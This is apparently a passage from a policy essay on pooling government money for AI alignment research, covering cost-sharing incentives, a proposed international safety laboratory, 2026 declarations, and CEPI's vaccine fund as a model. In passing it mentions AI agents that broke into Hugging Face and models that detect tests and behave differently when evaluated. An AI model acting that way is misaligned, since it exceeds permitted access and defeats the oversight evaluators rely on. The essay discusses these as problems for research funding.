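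But C has to believe that A and B will withdraw if it does. If C withdrew, A and B would do better by funding $18 billion together than by going back to $10 billion, so they would be tempted to ignore their own rule. If C expects this, it will withdraw and keep its $3.5 billion.

Members-only benefits don't depend on a threat. C would stay even under the proportional split if membership itself were worth at least $4.3 billion to it.

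| Arrangement | C pays | C loses by leaving | Does C stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional split, others continue without C | $6 billion | $1.7 billion | No |
| Proportional split, agreement ends without C | $6 billion | $5.3 billion | No |
| Matching, others continue without C | $3.5 billion | $1.7 billion | No |
| Matching, agreement ends without C | $3.5 billion | $5.3 billion | Yes |
| Proportional split, others continue, and membership is worth $5 billion to C | $6 billion | $6.7 billion | Yes |

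A fund can't keep its alignment methods for members without giving up much of the benefit to the world. It can offer members other things, such as a vote on which projects to support, training for national experts, or grants for researchers in their countries. Canada got grants for its researchers from the Alignment Project. But a fund that has to spend money in every member country may turn down a better proposal from somewhere else.

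### An international safety laboratory

Governments could also hire researchers to work together in one place. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed would have its own engineers, a great deal of computing power, and access to leading models through agreements with their developers. Countries disagree about how serious the risks are, so Ho and colleagues expected that the American and British governments, AI companies and nonprofit groups would probably have to start the project, though others could join later.

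Ho and colleagues also suggested a members-only benefit. The laboratory would publish its safety findings, which are its most important results, while member countries would jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. CERN has a similar approach. The incentive would work only if the laboratory invented something worth licensing.

The proposal has two serious difficulties if the laboratory recruits its staff from AI companies: those companies may have fewer people checking models before release, and safety researchers may learn less about how developers build new systems. Ho and colleagues suggested letting researchers hold jobs at both the laboratory and a company. Public institutes could lose people too, as AISI did when Geoffrey Irving left and co-founded Resolution. A laboratory would contribute most if it attracted scientists from other fields, as the Alignment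 Project has tried to do.

Developers may also refuse to share their models, since a visiting researcher could copy the weights or work out how to build a competing system. Ho and colleagues thought limited membership and strict security might help. Researchers can run many tests without seeing the weights. They need the weights to study how a model reasons internally, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough.

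Ho and colleagues were unsure whether a laboratory would be the best way to make progress, and they didn't propose a budget. A large laboratory makes more sense if alignment research needs expensive experiments on leading models, but grants to sixty teams may be a better use of the money if the research needs many different ideas.

### Recent international declarations

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for stronger control of the most capable AI models. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they wanted companies to have their models independently tested before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify compliance, and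 bring governments together when AI reached agreed levels of capability.

This institution would be more like a regulator than a research laboratory, and the signatories promised no money for it. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing, but did not say who would pay. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the call came out.

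Britain, France, Japan and six other governments signed a declaration in Paris on November 9, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise to publish test results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and to create a shared public repository that could hold testing tools and results. They specifically mention misaligned models and loss of control. The repository would be a public good, but the declaration includes no budget for maintaining it or for alignment research.

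The United States and China have signed neither document. In the $40 billion example, B and C wouldn't gain by starting a fund without A. Together they would want $14 billion of research, but A would stop paying, so they would pay the full $14 billion for only $4 billion more research than before. Real governments risk less by acting first, because American public spending on alignment is still so small that they would lose little if it stopped entirely. Britain will have a chance to ask other governments for money when it takes over the G20 presidency, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to use to broker a global agreement on AI.

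## The vaccine fund CEPI as a model for pooled research

Governments have already built a large pooled research fund without waiting for the United States. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for the development of vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. Germany, Japan and Norway became its first government funders in 2017, and it has since raised billions of dollars, though less than it asked for.

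CEPI grew out of the Ebola epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. Canadian government scientists had developed a vaccine about a decade earlier, and it had protected monkeys. But nobody had paid to finish testing it in people, because outbreaks were rare and most of the likely patients were poor. Researchers showed in Guinea in 2015 that it worked, but by then the epidemic was fading. "The international response was too late," Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, said at CEPI's launch, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *CEPI Initiative Aims to Prepare Vaccines to Speed Up Global Response* (2017).

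### How the fund works

CEPI chooses diseases, invites proposals, and pays companies and universities to do the work rather than running its own vaccine laboratories. Its first targets were Lassa fever, Nipah virus and MERS, which is caused by a relative of the Covid-19 virus. Outside experts review the proposals. CEPI divides each project into stages and pays for the next stage only if the last one went well. It usually backs several vaccines against the same disease, since most candidates fail.

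Funders and independent experts share control of CEPI. Four of the board's twelve voting members represent the funders, and the other eight are independent, with experience in areas such as vaccine science, industry and finance. A separate council of funders must approve any single investment above $100 million. A government can therefore help block a very large project, but it can't easily steer ordinary grants to its own laboratories.

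Grantees also accept conditions on who gets the vaccine. CEPI's principle is that doses should go first to the people who need them to end an outbreak, regardless of their ability to pay. Some contracts let CEPI give the project to another manufacturer if the developer can't or won't continue. CEPI's first policy on access, from 2017, set out detailed terms on prices, data and intellectual property. Large vaccine companies objected, and in 2018 CEPI replaced it with a much shorter document that left most of the details to individual contracts. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières protested that CEPI had given up too much.

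### Targets and pledges

| Funding round | Target | Money raised or pledged | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, January 2017 | $1 billion | $460 million | Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome |
| One year later | $1 billion | $625 million | The same funders, with Belgium, Australia and Canada |
| Summit in March 2022, for 2022–2026 | $3.5 billion | $1.54 billion | 13 countries and two foundations |
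| For 2027–2031, by September 2026 | $3.6 billion | $1.1 billion secured early, then about $340 million in pledges | Germany and the foundations, then the EU, Britain, Norway, Singapore and Ethiopia |

The launch figure comes from CEPI (2017) and the next from Devex's *CEPI a year in*. CEPI raised 44% of its target at the 2022 summit, according to *Steps Taken, a Leap Required*, a statement by campaigners for pandemic preparedness. Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, explained that some governments weren't ready to announce a pledge and that others had pledged for fewer than five years, according to Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*. CEPI therefore probably ended up receiving more than the summit total.

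Not all of the $1.1 billion for the latest round is new money. Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* reports that it consists of early German pledges and money carried over from earlier foundation grants for existing vaccine programs. CEPI still needed $2.5 billion. In May 2026 the European Union pledged €73.7 million and Singapore $12 million (CEPI, 2026). In September Norway pledged $106 million, Britain up to $134 million, and Ethiopia an amount too small to change the rounded total (CEPI, 2026). Together these pledges cover less than a seventh of the $2.5 billion.

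### Who paid and who didn't

John-Arne Røttingen, CEPI's first head, called contributions "a premium they need to pay for global health security" in Science's *A half-billion-dollar bid to develop vaccines against the next viral threat* (2017). An insurer can refuse to cover a customer who hasn't paid, but a country that gives CEPI nothing still benefits when a vaccine stops an outbreak abroad, and it can often buy the vaccine too.

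About 180 members of the United Nations pledged no money at CEPI's 2022 summit. The campaigners noted that governments offered political support and money in nearly equal measure. Japan pledged $300 million and Britain $211 million, together about two-fifths of the government total. This is roughly the pattern free-riding would produce, although many of the countries that gave nothing were poor, and European finance ministries were also dealing with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had begun less than two weeks earlier.

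The list of funders fits the theory less well. CEPI cites an estimate that future pandemics could cost the world more than $700 billion a year on average. Its new plan would cost $720 million a year, so preventing about 0.1% of those losses would cover the cost. If losses are proportional to income, the United States, with a quarter of the world economy, would gain from paying the whole bill if CEPI prevented 0.4% of them. Norway has less than half a percent of the world economy, so CEPI would have to prevent more than a fifth of all pandemic losses for each dollar Norway gave to bring Norwegians a dollar of benefit.

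Yet Norway was a founder and the United States wasn't. Norway's latest pledge comes to about $19 per inhabitant, compared with about $2 for Britain's. In NATO, by contrast, the largest member carried a disproportionate share of the cost. Norway gets some private benefits, since CEPI has its headquarters in Oslo, but these hardly seem worth the $106 million it pledged. Norway's minister of international development spoke for the pledge, which suggests the government sees it at least partly as aid. Governments that care somewhat about foreigners may be more useful founders of a pooled fund than those with the most to gain.

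The United States later gave money to CEPI through its aid agency, USAID, but it spent far more on its own vaccines. Its Covid-19 program, Operation Warp Speed, cost more than $10 billion and secured early doses for Americans. A country that spends this much is funding its own work to get control and priority access, which a common fund can't offer to every member.

India shows that countries can also join without paying at the start. Wellcome names it among the founding governments, but CEPI's launch announcement doesn't list it among the funders of the first $460 million.

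Foundations don't seem to have displaced government funding. Wellcome and the Gates Foundation supplied $200 million at CEPI's launch, or 43% of the total. At the 2022 summit they pledged $300 million, but their share fell to 19% because governments had increased their contributions much more. The pandemic explains much of that increase, so it isn't clear how much the foundations' early money contributed to it.

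### What the money produced

Covid-19 was CEPI's first big test. The World Health Organization learned of the outbreak on December 31, 2019, and by January 23 CEPI had announced three vaccine projects, according to its strategy for 2022 to 2026 (CEPI (2021)). It could move this fast because it was already paying for work on MERS and on methods that developers could adapt to a new virus. CEPI became the first funder of nine Covid-19 vaccine developers.

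The first three projects had very different results. The University of Queensland abandoned its vaccine because it made some people test falsely positive for HIV. Inovio's didn't win approval in the United States or Europe. Moderna's became one of the most widely used vaccines in the world, but CEPI paid only about $1 million towards it, while the American government paid nearly $1 billion for its development and much more for doses. In its strategy, CEPI credits itself with a key role in cutting vaccine development from years to between 12 and 18 months. That fairly describes its early grants, but most of the money to finish development came from elsewhere.

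CEPI also helped to set up COVAX, a scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the whole world. Rich countries ordered first and bought most of the early doses directly from manufacturers. Each dose could go to only one person, so poorer countries had to wait even after vaccines had been developed.

Much of the money also arrived only after people had started dying of Covid-19. Britain, which wasn't among the first funders, gave CEPI £250 million for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, then pledged £160 million in 2022 and up to £100 million in 2026. A fall was to be expected after the emergency, but the 2022 and 2026 pledges were both for preparedness, and the later one was still smaller. A CEPI (2021) review had recommended that the organization do more to secure sustainable funding and build closer links with researchers in poorer countries.

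CEPI's main goal now is to have a vaccine ready for approval within 100 days of identifying a new threat. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how far off this is. It involves Bundibugyo virus, a kind of Ebola known since 2007 that still has no licensed vaccine. CEPI was already calling the outbreak deeply concerning on May 19, 2026. 100 days later, CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026) announced up to $16.5 million for a fifth candidate, which had not yet reached human trials. By September 13 there had been more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).

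The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which monitors progress towards the goal, had warned in January that the world's readiness was "increasingly fragile" (IPPS, 2026). In June, IPPS, CEPI and three other health organizations admitted in a joint statement, *Accelerating Action for Pandemic Preparedness in 2026* (IPPS, 2026), that no vaccines, medicines or diagnostic tests were ready to deploy. They concluded that preparation has to include rare and neglected viruses. CEPI's first list of three diseases was a sensible way to spend limited money, but two later emergencies came from diseases that were not on it.

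### What an alignment fund could copy

Most proposals for international AI research are based on models other than CEPI. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* draws lessons from CERN and the UN's climate science panel. Ho and colleagues mention two other health partnerships, Gavi and the Global Fund, but as models for spreading access to AI rather than for safety research. Chatham House, a British think tank, noted that no single global institution was promoting or researching safer AI, and described a proposal for an international research coalition. A detailed plan for a "CEPI for AI safety" is hard to find, which is a little surprising because CEPI's model, unlike CERN's, doesn't require governments to agree on a site or researchers to leave their jobs.

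CEPI's division of control would be the first feature worth copying. AI companies already contribute to the Alignment Project and would be natural donors to a larger fund. If they and the contributing governments held only a third of the votes, a company would find it harder to steer grants away from research that might embarrass it. Independent members could be hard to find, however, because many alignment experts have worked for a leading developer or depend on the same few philanthropists.

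Paying in stages would also suit a field with many untested ideas. Suppose a fund has ten methods to try, and each needs a $1 million trial on a small model and then a $20 million full trial. Running every trial would cost $210 million. If the small trials rule out seven methods, the fund spends $70 million and has $140 million left for other ideas. It should keep more than one approach going for each kind of failure, as CEPI has done for Bundibugyo, because researchers can't tell in advance which will work on more capable models.

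CEPI moved quickly in January 2020 because it could build on existing contracts and research. An alignment fund could similarly keep some money in reserve and sign agreements with several research teams in advance. When AI systems misbehaved in a new way, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, those teams could start work within days instead of waiting months for a grant competition. The fund should also submit to outside evaluation. CEPI (2025) published an independent review of its current strategy with its management's response, which is more than most AI safety funders do.

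Access terms would be simpler for alignment than for vaccines. Vaccine terms have to cover who gets scarce doses and at what price, but any number of developers can use a published training method. An alignment fund could require grantees to publish their results and code, with exceptions for findings that would help attackers. It could also keep the right to pass a project to another team if a grantee shelved it.

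### What would need a substitute

Vaccine researchers know how to measure success. In the Guinea trial, some contacts of Ebola patients got the vaccine immediately and others got it after three weeks. From ten days on, the first group had no cases and the second had 16. Regulators in many countries accept such evidence. Alignment researchers have no agreed test, and a good score on existing tests may mean little, as Anthropic found when it trained Claude on near-copies of them.

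Nobody can run a trial like Guinea's when a disease isn't spreading, so before an outbreak vaccine developers rely on indirect evidence, such as whether animals survive infection and whether volunteers produce antibodies. Alignment researchers likewise study today's models to learn about more dangerous ones that don't exist yet. But unlike a virus, some AI models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. An alignment fund would therefore need independent examiners, perhaps the national AI institutes, who keep their tests secret from grantees and change the tests often. Even then, passing would justify the next grant but wouldn't show that a method was safe to rely on.

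Once a vaccine works, governments and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, can order it, and a manufacturer earns money by supplying it. Alignment methods have no such buyers, so the fund would also need another way to get them used. A handful of companies decide whether to use a method, and they may refuse if it makes their models slower or less useful. Partial use is a bigger problem than it is for vaccines, because immunizing the people around each patient can end an outbreak, while one developer who ignores a safety method might still cause a disaster. The fund could ask companies to agree, before a project starts, to try any method that passes the examiners' tests and to publish their reasons if they reject it. For the most dangerous systems, only a legal requirement would be strong enough.

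CEPI's access to what it needs for research would be the hardest feature to reproduce in an alignment fund. A university with a secure enough laboratory can study Lassa virus without permission from a competitor of its funder. The most capable AI models belong to a few companies, and some are never released. CEPI's money also gives it bargaining power, because $16.5 million matters to a vaccine company working on a disease with few paying customers, but it would matter very little to OpenAI or Google. AI companies could probably get an alignment fund to weaken its terms, since vaccine companies could get CEPI to do so even for diseases they had little interest in. Governments would have to secure access to the models by law or through their institutes' agreements with developers.

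Copying CEPI would not solve the problem of countries that don't pay, but a fund can do a lot of good even if it misses its target. The $1.54 billion pledged at the disappointing 2022 summit comes to about $308 million a year over five years, more than eight times the Alignment Project's total funding. If three or four willing governments and a few foundations could raise even a third of that for alignment, they would have enough to start. They should arrange access to the leading models before asking for money, or much of it will go to studying models that the companies have already replaced.
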